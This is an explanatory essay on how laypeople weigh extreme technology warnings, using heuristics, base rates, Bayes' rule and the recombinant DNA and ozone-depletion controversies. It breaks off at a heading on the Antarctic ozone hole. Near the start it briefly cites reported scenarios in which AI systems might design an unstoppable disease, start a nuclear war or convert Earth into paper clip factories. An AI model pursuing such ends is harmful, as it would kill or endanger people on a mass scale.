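# How Laypeople Judge Extreme Warnings About Technology

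## Extreme technology warnings and the shortcuts people judge them by

An extreme warning is a claim that a technology could cause harm far outside ordinary experience, up to human extinction. Scientists and engineers have issued several in the past half-century. In the 1970s biologists warned that moving genes between organisms might create new diseases, and chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could thin the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In the 1980s atmospheric scientists argued that smoke from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail when 1999 became 2000.

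The best-known extreme warnings today are about artificial intelligence. People who work in the AI industry say that AI could kill all humans within the decade, as Brown reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026). ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes some scenarios that researchers have proposed, in which AI systems might design an unstoppable disease, start a nuclear war or, in one thought experiment, turn the whole Earth into paper clip factories.

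Most people who hear such warnings are laypeople, with no expertise in the technology. They still have to decide whether to believe a warning and, as voters or customers, whether to support doing anything about it.

### Why laypeople cannot check the claim directly

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, divided the statements in an expert's argument into "exoteric" and "esoteric" ones. A layperson may be able to check exoteric statements, which lie outside the expert's field, but not esoteric statements, which belong to it. Sometimes the vocabulary is the obstacle, but often the layperson understands an esoteric statement and still cannot verify it. For example, ABC News reports that researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control systems have strict safeguards.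 Anyone can understand that conclusion, but very few people can inspect the safeguards.

Taking every premise on trust would not solve the problem because, as Goldman pointed out, laypeople also need expertise to judge how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion and to know which objections might defeat it. Extreme warnings are harder still to judge. Only extinction itself would settle a forecast of extinction, whereas a layperson who doubts a forecast of rain can wait a day and see.

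Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman objected that people who lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have grounds to think those reasons are good. He listed five places to look for such grounds: how the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree, what credentials they hold, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. All of this evidence is about the people making the claim, so the listener can use it only indirectly to judge the claim itself.

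In practice people use indirect evidence of this kind together with cruder signs, and four shortcuts matter most for extreme warnings.

One shortcut is absurdity, where a claim seems false because it is very unlike anything the listener has known. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that arguments for AI doomsday don't hold water and are "sci-fi". Anyone can call the arguments sci-fi without examining them, but judging whether they hold water requires that examination.

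People also judge how expert and trustworthy the speaker is, qualities that psychologists call source credibility. The same news story mentions a suspicion that AI companies describe worst cases to make their own work look important.

People also judge a warning by the size of the stated probability. Some treat a small chance as no chance, and others think only about how terrible the outcome would be.

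The last shortcut is the record of earlier warnings. People reason that if previous alarms came to nothing, the new one probably will too, as the villagers do in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. This differs from the track record on Goldman's list, which belongs to a particular expert. People who say "we have heard this before" are usually thinking of warnings by other people.

### Heuristics and biases

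Each of these shortcuts is a heuristic, meaning that it replaces a hard question with an easier one. For example, instead of working out whether a technology could end civilization, people may ask whether the warning sounds like something from a film. The answer to the easier question may carry some information about the answer to the harder one.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, called heuristics "quite useful" in general but sometimes the cause of severe and systematic errors. In their opening example, people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity, because more distant objects in any one scene look more blurred. But people use the same rule in haze, when everything looks blurred, and overestimate distances, and on very clear days they underestimate them. A bias is a systematic error of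 this kind, which a heuristic produces when people use it in conditions that do not suit it.

Using a heuristic is not necessarily a mistake. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, go further and argue that ignoring information can make judgments more accurate. A baseball player running to catch a high ball watches it and adjusts their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player reaches the spot where the ball comes down without computing its path from speed, angle and wind. The paper also describes take-the-best, a rule for comparing two things by checking the available clues from most to least reliable and deciding on the first one that tells them apart. For example, a person might judge which of two cities is larger by which one has a major-league soccer team. Averaged over 20 real data sets, take-the-best predicted better than multiple regression, the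 standard statistical method of weighing and adding all the clues, although it used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7.

These results challenge the idea that careful people avoid shortcuts, but they do not necessarily apply to warnings of catastrophe. The researchers in those 20 comparisons knew the right answers and could score each method against them. Extreme warnings offer few settled cases to learn from, and the technology is usually new. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) treat the accuracy of a heuristic in an uncertain world as an empirical question, and that seems right for the four shortcuts too. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who severely criticizes dismissing forecasts as absurd, grants in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* that the absurdity heuristic usually works for everyday objects. For example, it correctly predicts that they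 will not fall upward, except for helium balloons.

### False alarms, missed warnings and base rates

A listener can believe a false alarm and take useless precautions against a danger that does not exist, or dismiss a true warning (a missed warning) and suffer the harm.

When no disaster follows a warning, the warning may have been a false alarm, or people may have heeded it in time to prevent the disaster. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, count every warning that the event does not follow as false. This is reasonable for storms, which people can't prevent by preparing, but preparations can prevent a technological disaster. Counting averted disasters as false alarms would make the people who issued the warnings look worse the more successful they were.

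For a given amount of information, a more credulous public misses fewer true warnings but believes more false ones, and a more sceptical public does the reverse. People need better information to reduce one error without increasing the other.

How sceptical to be depends partly on the base rate, the share of comparable past warnings that proved true. People often neglect base rates. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some participants learned that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the opposite. The odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times as high in the first condition, but the two sets of participants gave essentially the same answers.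 One sketch, about a capable, married man of 30 whose colleagues liked him, was written to give no clue to his profession. Both sets of participants put the chance that he was an engineer at one half. With no sketch at all, participants used the base rate correctly.

An extreme warning comes with a vivid story and clues about the speaker's manner and motive. These details may well lead people to overlook the base rate, just as a personality sketch can.

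Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to combine a base rate with a further sign. Its simplest version uses odds. The odds of a claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines them, are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. The rule is then:

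odds after seeing the sign = likelihood ratio × odds before

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the sign is.

Suppose that 0.5% of extreme warnings are true, that 90% of the false ones sound absurd, and that 60% of the true ones do as well. These numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from a count of real warnings. The odds at the start are 0.5 to 99.5, or 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio of sounding absurd is 60% divided by 90%, or two thirds. Multiplying gives odds of about 1 to 299, a probability of about 0.33%. The same sum in whole warnings looks like this:

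| Out of 10,000 extreme warnings | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Those that sound absurd | 30 | 8,955 | 0.33% |
| Those that do not sound absurd | 20 | 995 | 2.0% |

Sounding absurd lowers the probability that the warning is true, as common sense expects, but only from 0.5% to 0.33%. A listener who says "nearly all the false ones sound like this" is correct but has learned little, because most of the true ones sound like this too. Almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the low base rate. In this example, the listener learns more when a warning does not sound absurd, since such a warning is four times as likely to be true as the average one.

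A listener with several signs can multiply their likelihood ratios together. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) uses the example of Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease that affects about 1 person in 15,000. Certain eye problems are ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, and an unusual ability to wrap the hand around the wrist is nine times as common. Together the two signs raise the odds ninety-fold, but the disease is so rare that a person with both is still only about 0.6% likely to have it.

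The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent once one knows whether the claim is true, and with warnings they often are not. A speaker may seem unreliable because the claim sounds absurd, and a listener who marks the claim down for both reasons counts the same doubt twice. Agreement among experts can instead make a claim seem more credible than it is. Goldman gives the example of a rumour, which becomes no more credible when a second and a third person repeat what they heard from the same source.

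### Acting on a warning one doubts

A warning with a 0.33% probability of being true is almost certainly false. Whether to act on it depends on what could be lost by acting or not acting, as well as on how likely the warning is to be true.

Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would avert if the danger is real, and p the probability that the danger is real. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C divided by L.

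Roulston and Smith apply this to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run up the hill, a response costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to nine in ten of his alarms could be false without his having done anything wrong. The physician Nesse (2018) uses the same rule in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why bodies produce so much needless pain, anxiety and vomiting. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a lion is above 1%, and at that threshold there is no lion in 99 of every 100 cases.

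Suppose, again for illustration, that the catastrophe in an extreme warning would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution against it. The threshold for acting is then 0.1%. A listener who gives the absurd-sounding warning a 0.33% chance of being true is above that threshold, and may rightly think the warning false and still support the precaution. Acting on all 8,985 absurd-sounding warnings in the table would cost 8,985 times the price of one precaution, while averting the 30 real catastrophes among them would save 30,000 times that price.

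Absurdity alone would justify doing nothing here only if it lowered the probability from 0.5% to below 0.1%. For that to happen, fewer than about 18% of true warnings would have to sound absurd, instead of 60%. Anyone who dismisses a warning of this kind purely because of how it sounds is in effect assuming a similarly low figure.

The rule assumes that the precaution would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only a quarter, the threshold rises to 0.4% and the same listener should decline it. The rule also assumes that the precaution requires little sacrifice, which may be true of a safety test but is a poor description of giving up a useful technology altogether. And as the imagined loss grows, the threshold shrinks towards zero, so the rule would seem to require a response to a sufficiently terrible story on almost no evidence.

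Real listeners, moreover, do not follow the rule. Aesop's villagers gave up after two or three false alarms, when weighing costs against losses would have justified tolerating more. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that becomes less willing to respond as false alarms become more common. Under their simplest assumptions, and with a precaution that costs very little compared with the loss, forecasters do best to hold back any warning they think less than 58% likely to come true, a far higher threshold than costs and losses alone would set. The UK's Met Office used a similar figure, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. The gain from raising the threshold largely disappears when confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, which is probably closer to the situation with extreme warnings about technology. Roulston and Smith preferred that forecasters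 state the probability and let people compare it with their own costs and losses.

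## Recombinant DNA: a warning from the researchers, judged by a lay panel

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting genes out of one organism and joining them to the DNA of another. Some of the researchers developing the technique warned that it might create new diseases, and in 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. Two years later the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, asked a panel of residents whether the research was safe enough to continue there. The panel spent months examining the warning, which laypeople rarely do, and scientists later tested the danger by experiment.

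### Gene splicing and the feared accident

DNA is the long molecule that carries an organism's genes. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), explained it to Congress with a string of toy beads (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, 1977). Red and green beads stood for sets of genes, and yellow beads for the signals that switch them on and off. Many bacteria also carry small, separate rings of DNA called plasmids.

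To splice genes, a biologist uses an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points and leaves "sticky" ends. Two pieces cut by the same enzyme will join, even if they came from different organisms. The biologist can open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, add a foreign gene, close the ring and put it back into a bacterium. When the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign gene along with its own.

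The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which was easy to grow and better known to biologists than almost any other organism. Some strains live in the human gut.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the NIH's director during the controversy, traces the warning to a telephone call in 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the combination into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard of the plan and rang Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

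The feared cancer epidemic could happen only if several steps all occurred. Bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes would have to get out of the laboratory, perhaps inside a researcher who had swallowed some. They would have to survive in the gut or pass the genes to other bacteria there, and spread from person to person. The virus genes would then have to enter human cells and cause cancer. Nobody could say how likely any of these steps was.

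There was already some reassuring evidence about the last step. Manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey cells, and several million people had received doses contaminated with SV40. Experts who reviewed the records in January 1973 saw no sign of a change in cancer rates, although they wanted a fuller study. By then, Berg had already postponed the experiment.

### The researchers' own pause

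In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference about joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The biologists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

Berg's committee answered in a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signatories also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

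This was a guarded warning. The signatories said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and gave no probability of disaster. They also admitted the pause would delay worthwhile experiments, including some they might have done themselves. A listener who looks at speakers' interests, as Goldman suggests, would have had some reason to take the signatories seriously. Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

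About 150 biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume the research. Most were experts on genes rather than epidemics. When one panel proposed strict rules, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The people who raised the alarm were experts on gene splicing, but judging whether a bacterium could spread through a city took different expertise. A layperson who asked only whether the speakers were eminent biologists would have missed that difference.

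James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without the panel's strict rules. Singer asked what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed that the work carried "absolutely no hazard". He also promoted biological containment, the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning a large majority voted to resume most of the work with safeguards and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. Fredrickson records that only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement.

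The NIH turned these decisions into detailed guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. The guidelines combined biological containment with four levels of physical containment, from P1 (least restrictive) to P4 (most restrictive). Riskier experiments needed more of both. Singer told a scientific meeting the following year that the guidelines had to rely on judgment and consensus because too little was known. Singer thought people who predicted certain disaster were as misleading as those who promised that no hazard was possible.

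### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory for this research, and some of its own biologists objected. In June 1976 a local newspaper, the *Boston Phoenix*, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the article reached Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, after a secretary noticed it. Vellucci knew little about molecular biology, but he had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

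Mayor Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he greeted the Harvard delegation by telling them to "refrain from using the alphabet," because most people in the room were laypeople who did not understand the scientists' abbreviations.

All the shortcuts described earlier appeared in this case. Vellucci told the hearing that anything might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". The comparison made an invisible danger easy to imagine. Resemblance to fiction can also make a warning easy to dismiss, and Vellucci complained that some people took the remark as "a big joke". When a Harvard biochemist said that the work was safe, the mayor recalled waking one morning as a child to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, and pointed out that the university poured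 chemicals into sewers that overflowed into the river.

Councillors also asked the scientists whether there was "zero risk". The scientists answered in terms of probability, which was poorly received (Cambridge Day, 2026). They sounded evasive because they could not honestly say "none", although nobody can promise zero risk for any activity. Flat reassurance also drew distrust. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who opposed the laboratory, said that officials who claimed there was "absolutely no danger" were the last people to trust with the public's health (GBH News, *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026).

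Bob Neer, a resident who later helped to write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' willingness to pause their work as an admission of guilt: "Where there's smoke, there's fire." The inference was somewhat reasonable, since scientists are more likely to stop work that worries them. But the signatories had paused because they did not know the risk, as they said in their letter, so the pause was not an admission that the work was dangerous.

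One councillor, Saundra Graham, thought there "must be a great division" among scientists if politicians had to settle the question. This was a fair inference, since there were Nobel prizewinners on both sides. The disagreement left the council without an expert consensus to follow.

After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It covered only experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, according to *Current Opinion*, an article from the time in the magazine of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had criticized the research. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also decided to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. David Clem, a councillor at the time, told GBH News that this took the issue away from grandstanding politicians by slowing things down.

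### The residents' review board

Choosing the panel's members raised Goldman's problem of how a non-expert should weigh experts who disagree. In the City of Cambridge's letter to its council (1976), city manager James Sullivan rejected two kinds of board. A board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens would spend its time trying to sway the neutral members. A board of biologists would be hard to fill, because the dispute was among scientists and most people who knew the subject would already have a view. Sullivan also mentioned the problem of letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. He therefore appointed residents from different walks of life.

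The nine appointees included:

- the city's health commissioner;
- a physician certified in infectious diseases;
- a public health nurse who was also a social worker;
- a structural engineer;
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors;
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes;
- a former city councillor;
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee;
- Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar of science and society.

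None of the nine did biological research, but the infectious-disease physician probably knew more about how germs spread among people than many of the biologists at Asilomar did. Krimsky was close to Science for the People, so he came to the panel with some views already formed.

The board had the narrow task of considering whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, so it reviewed the NIH guidelines, laboratory design, the monitoring of safety rules and the plans for accidents such as fires. It could hire consultants and demand reports from the universities' safety committees. In its report, it set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as beyond its remit.

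Over about five months the members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Like a jury, they heard both sides, and they cross-examined the experts themselves. They could put one expert's objection to another and see how well the second answered, which people at a single noisy hearing cannot do. Such exchanges are the first source of evidence on Goldman's list, but they can mislead, because a good debater can win with a bad case. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, but that they also had the existing data on their side.

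Scheffler reports that the board wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Prosecutors must meet that standard to prove guilt in a criminal court, but here researchers had to meet it to prove their work safe. Taken literally, the standard would have ended the research, since nobody could supply such proof in 1976. In practice, the members accepted less proof and asked which precautions would make the remaining doubt tolerable.

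The board reported unanimously in January 1977 that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The most important was that every P3 experiment should use a weakened host of at least grade EK-2, a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report from the time in the same student newspaper, gives Hayes's reason, which was that the requirement added "one more caution" and caused the researcher little trouble. This follows the rule of comparing the burden of a precaution with the loss it might prevent. Because the burden was small, the board could judge the precaution worth taking without knowing the probability of an epidemic.

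The board also called for health monitoring of laboratory workers. In February the council voted unanimously to make nearly all the recommendations law. The ordinance banned P4 research, created a city biohazards committee and applied the federal rules to privately funded work, which the NIH had no power to control.

Both opponents and supporters of the research praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said that the members had educated themselves well and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, objected only that the EK-2 requirement was stricter than necessary. Singer told her fellow scientists that the report should quiet doubts about whether laypeople could deal with complex technical issues. Berg seems to have kept such doubts. According to the National Library of Medicine, he was among the scientists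 who protested when the US government later added non-scientists to the committee that oversaw the federal guidelines, fearing that laymen would not understand the issues.

### How scientists tested the danger

While Cambridge deliberated, the case for alarm was weakening. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had taken the 1974 warning so seriously that he stopped some of his own experiments. He then bred a strain of *E. coli* that could not get the nutrients it needed in the gut and was killed by bile salts. Ordinary K-12 also proved unlikely to cause an epidemic. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, scientists concluded that there was no serious risk of it becoming a dangerous gut germ. Fredrickson writes that the reasoning needed to reach this conclusion had been available at Asilomar, but the debate there moved too fast for people to absorb it.

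Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led the most direct test of the feared accident. Their team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. Mice catch polyoma very easily, so even a small escape of working virus genes should have produced infections. The mice given the living bacteria did not become infected. In related tests, some forms of the spliced DNA did infect mice when the researchers injected them directly, though far less readily than the virus itself.

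These results, published in 1979, made the original scenario look very unlikely. They could not rule out every danger, because the team had tested only one virus in one kind of animal. They also had no bearing on the other half of the 1974 warning, which concerned genes for toxins and antibiotic resistance. Such genes might well make a bacterium more dangerous. When Singer said in 1977 that nobody knew whether recombinant DNA experiments could produce hazardous organisms, she made an exception for experiments with these genes.

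The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and later eased them further. By the time Harvard finished its disputed laboratory, the scientist who had asked for it could do the experiments in an ordinary one. Harvard never used the new laboratory for P3 work, according to *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), a history of the controversy and the archive that documented it.

### Needless alarm or cheap insurance

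Watson came to think the alarm had been needless. Berg defended the precautions as a small burden that guarded against possible harm at a time when nobody knew the risk.

The evidence on the danger itself favours Watson, and as far as anyone can tell, the feared tumour epidemic was a false alarm. The precautions cannot explain why no disaster came, because none came after the authorities relaxed them either. Companies went on to grow engineered bacteria in vats of thousands of litres. There were also accidents, as in 1982, when a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. Yet Cambridge Day found no known public health crisis linked to the research anywhere.

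That does not settle whether the scientists were wrong to raise it. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge of Asilomar must ignore everything learned afterwards, including the absence of harm. In 1974 the possible loss was enormous, its probability was unknown, and the first precaution was a pause of several months in a few kinds of experiment. Judged that way, Berg's position is the stronger one. Its weak point is the word "cheap", because the moratorium in Cambridge and the debate around it held up research there for seven months, according to The Economist's *One city's concern*. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere, and David Baltimore, a Nobel prizewinner at MIT, complained that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. Fredrickson also counts half a decade of recrimination between scientists and the public. Singer conceded that the colleagues who had predicted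 irrational public reactions were right, but thought that the duty not to harm others mattered more.

Some of these drawbacks later became benefits. In a retrospective for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, Scheffler argued that local rules had helped the biotechnology industry more than they hindered it. Companies found that Cambridge had already settled the dispute and would not suddenly change its rules, while neighbouring towns without rules were unpredictable. Vellucci himself welcomed Biogen's new plant in 1983, joking about the taxes it would pay. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

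George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear was "overblown and under blown at the same time". Church said that nearly all the debate was about accidental release and ignored people who might use the technique to cause harm on purpose. The board examined the danger the scientists had raised and was poorly placed to notice others.

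In an article also from 2025, Leber cautions against treating Cambridge as a model of public participation, arguing that journalists, activists and historians exaggerated the episode. Krimsky, for instance, sat on the board and then wrote one of the standard histories of the controversy, and reviewers at the time accused the book of bias. The praise from Wald and Meselson is better evidence of the board's quality, because they were on opposing sides and gave it on the night the board reported.

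## Ozone depletion: a warning dismissed as science fiction and then confirmed

In 1974, the year Berg's committee published its letter, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that the gas in spray cans would destroy part of the ozone layer. The damage would come from the ordinary use of a product found in most bathrooms, unlike the accident the biologists feared, which might never happen. People in the chemical industry called the idea science fiction, but many Americans stopped buying the cans. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica, where nobody had predicted one.

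### How a spray can harms the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. According to NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. A typical amount is only about 300 units, or three millimetres.

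Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, worked out what happens to them after they leave the can. Rain does not wash them out of the air, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them down. They can therefore last for 40 to 150 years, long enough for winds to carry them into the stratosphere. There they meet stronger ultraviolet light, which knocks off a chlorine atom:

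CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl

The chlorine then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, a free oxygen atom bonds with the captured one to form O₂, which releases the chlorine to start again. The net reaction, O + O₃ → 2 O₂, turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. According to a teaching slide from Columbia University, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules. At that rate, the chlorine in one gram of CF₂Cl₂ would destroy about eight kilograms of ozone.

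Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so chlorine thins the ozone layer without permanently using it up. But CFCs last so long that those already in the air would keep destroying ozone for decades after people stopped releasing them. Molina and Rowland expected CFC concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 levels. If people waited for visible damage before acting, considerably more would follow.

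### Why it sounded like science fiction

CFCs had an excellent safety record. They had replaced refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive and sometimes deadly, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion. Molina and Rowland were asking people to believe that spraying deodorant could damage the ozone layer because the gas was so harmless at ground level. Years of safe use were good evidence that the gas would not poison anyone or catch fire, but not about its effect on the stratosphere, so the absurdity heuristic was poorly suited to judging this warning.

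Some doubts sounded scientific, such as the mistaken objection that CFCs would sink because their molecules are several times heavier than air. Winds mix the atmosphere much faster than heavy gases can settle out of it, and in 1975 researchers used balloons to collect CFCs from the stratosphere. A layperson could easily have understood the objection without knowing the answer to it.

The prediction also came from calculations, since nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. An article in Perfumer & Flavorist, a trade magazine for an industry that sold much of its product in spray cans, put quotation marks around the word "model" when describing the computer program.

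The best-known dismissal came from DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs. *DU PONT*, a Greenpeace briefing, quotes the chair of the company's board calling the theory "a science fiction tale", "a load of rubbish" and "utter nonsense". It cites the 16 July 1975 issue of *Chemical Weekly*, probably meaning the trade magazine *Chemical Week*. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, from the environmental campaign group EIA, instead attributes the phrase "pure science fiction" to an unnamed senior DuPont official. The exact wording, and perhaps the speaker, are therefore less certain than the remark's frequent repetition suggests.

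DuPont's advertisements that year were more careful. The company promised to stop making the compounds if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, but it wanted more facts before a valuable industry was "hypothesized out of existence". EIA recalls that an article in the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* implied that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents.

A listener who compared the two sides' interests would have noticed that DuPont stood to lose a large business, while the chemists had nothing to sell. That was a reason to discount the company's confidence, but not its request for more evidence, since the science in 1975 had large gaps. The weakness in DuPont's position was that CFCs would keep accumulating while everyone waited for the facts.

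### The spray-can boycott

The warning reached the public quickly. Science News' *Freon* (1974) reported it in September, three months after the original paper. Soon after, a young husband in *All in the Family*, a very popular television comedy, told his wife that her can of hair spray was a killer.

Shoppers began switching to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. Richard Benedick, who later led the US team in the treaty negotiations, wrote that the American market for spray cans fell by nearly two-thirds before the government acted, while the legal scholar Cass Sunstein put the drop at more than half. They may have been counting different years or products, but either drop is remarkable given that nobody had observed the danger.

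Companies and officials followed. In June 1975 Johnson Wax became the first major US company to announce that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. A federal report the same year supported the theory, and some states passed restrictions. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as a propellant except in essential uses such as some medical sprays, and the ban took full effect the following spring.

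The shoppers could not have checked the chemistry, but a roll-on deodorant cost about as much as a spray, so switching was sensible even for someone who thought the warning was probably false. The same reasoning led the Cambridge board to require weakened bacteria. Refrigerators and car air conditioners also contained CFCs, but there was no comparable boycott of those, presumably because people had no easy substitute. Many people may therefore have given up sprays without fully accepting the theory, either because they thought it plausible enough to justify a very small sacrifice or because the mention of skin cancer frightened them.

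The boycott also seems to have led many Americans to assume that the problem was solved once the spray cans were gone. But most other countries went on using CFCs in sprays, manufacturers found new markets for them in foams and electronics cleaning, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

### Estimates that would not settle

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at about their current rate.

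| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7%, with a range of 2% to 20% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The figures changed because chemists kept finding new reactions and measuring the known ones better. Early in 1976, for example, they realized that chlorine nitrate, a compound that locks up chlorine and temporarily stops it from attacking ozone, was more important than they had thought, and predicted losses dropped sharply. Science News covered the change under the title *Rumor and Confusion Follow Ozone Theory Revision* (1976). Rowland and Molina had done some of the work on chlorine nitrate themselves. Their willingness to publish results that weakened their own case was evidence of honesty that a layperson could have appreciated without following the chemistry.

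All four reports predicted a loss of ozone, but they disagreed about its size, and such large revisions could easily suggest to an outsider that the scientists did not know what they were talking about. The more tempting mistake was to trust the downward trend in the estimates. By 1984 the expected loss had shrunk for the second time in a row, and someone who had followed the subject closely had good reason to relax.

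DuPont also argued in 1979 that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected" (quoted in *DU PONT*). This was true, but it was weak evidence against the theory. *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) uses records from stations between Leningrad and southern Australia to illustrate how much the amount of ozone overhead varies with season and latitude. A gradual loss of one or two per cent would have been very hard to distinguish from this variation. Scientists would therefore have detected nothing by 1979 whether the theory was true or false, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

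### The hole over Antarctica

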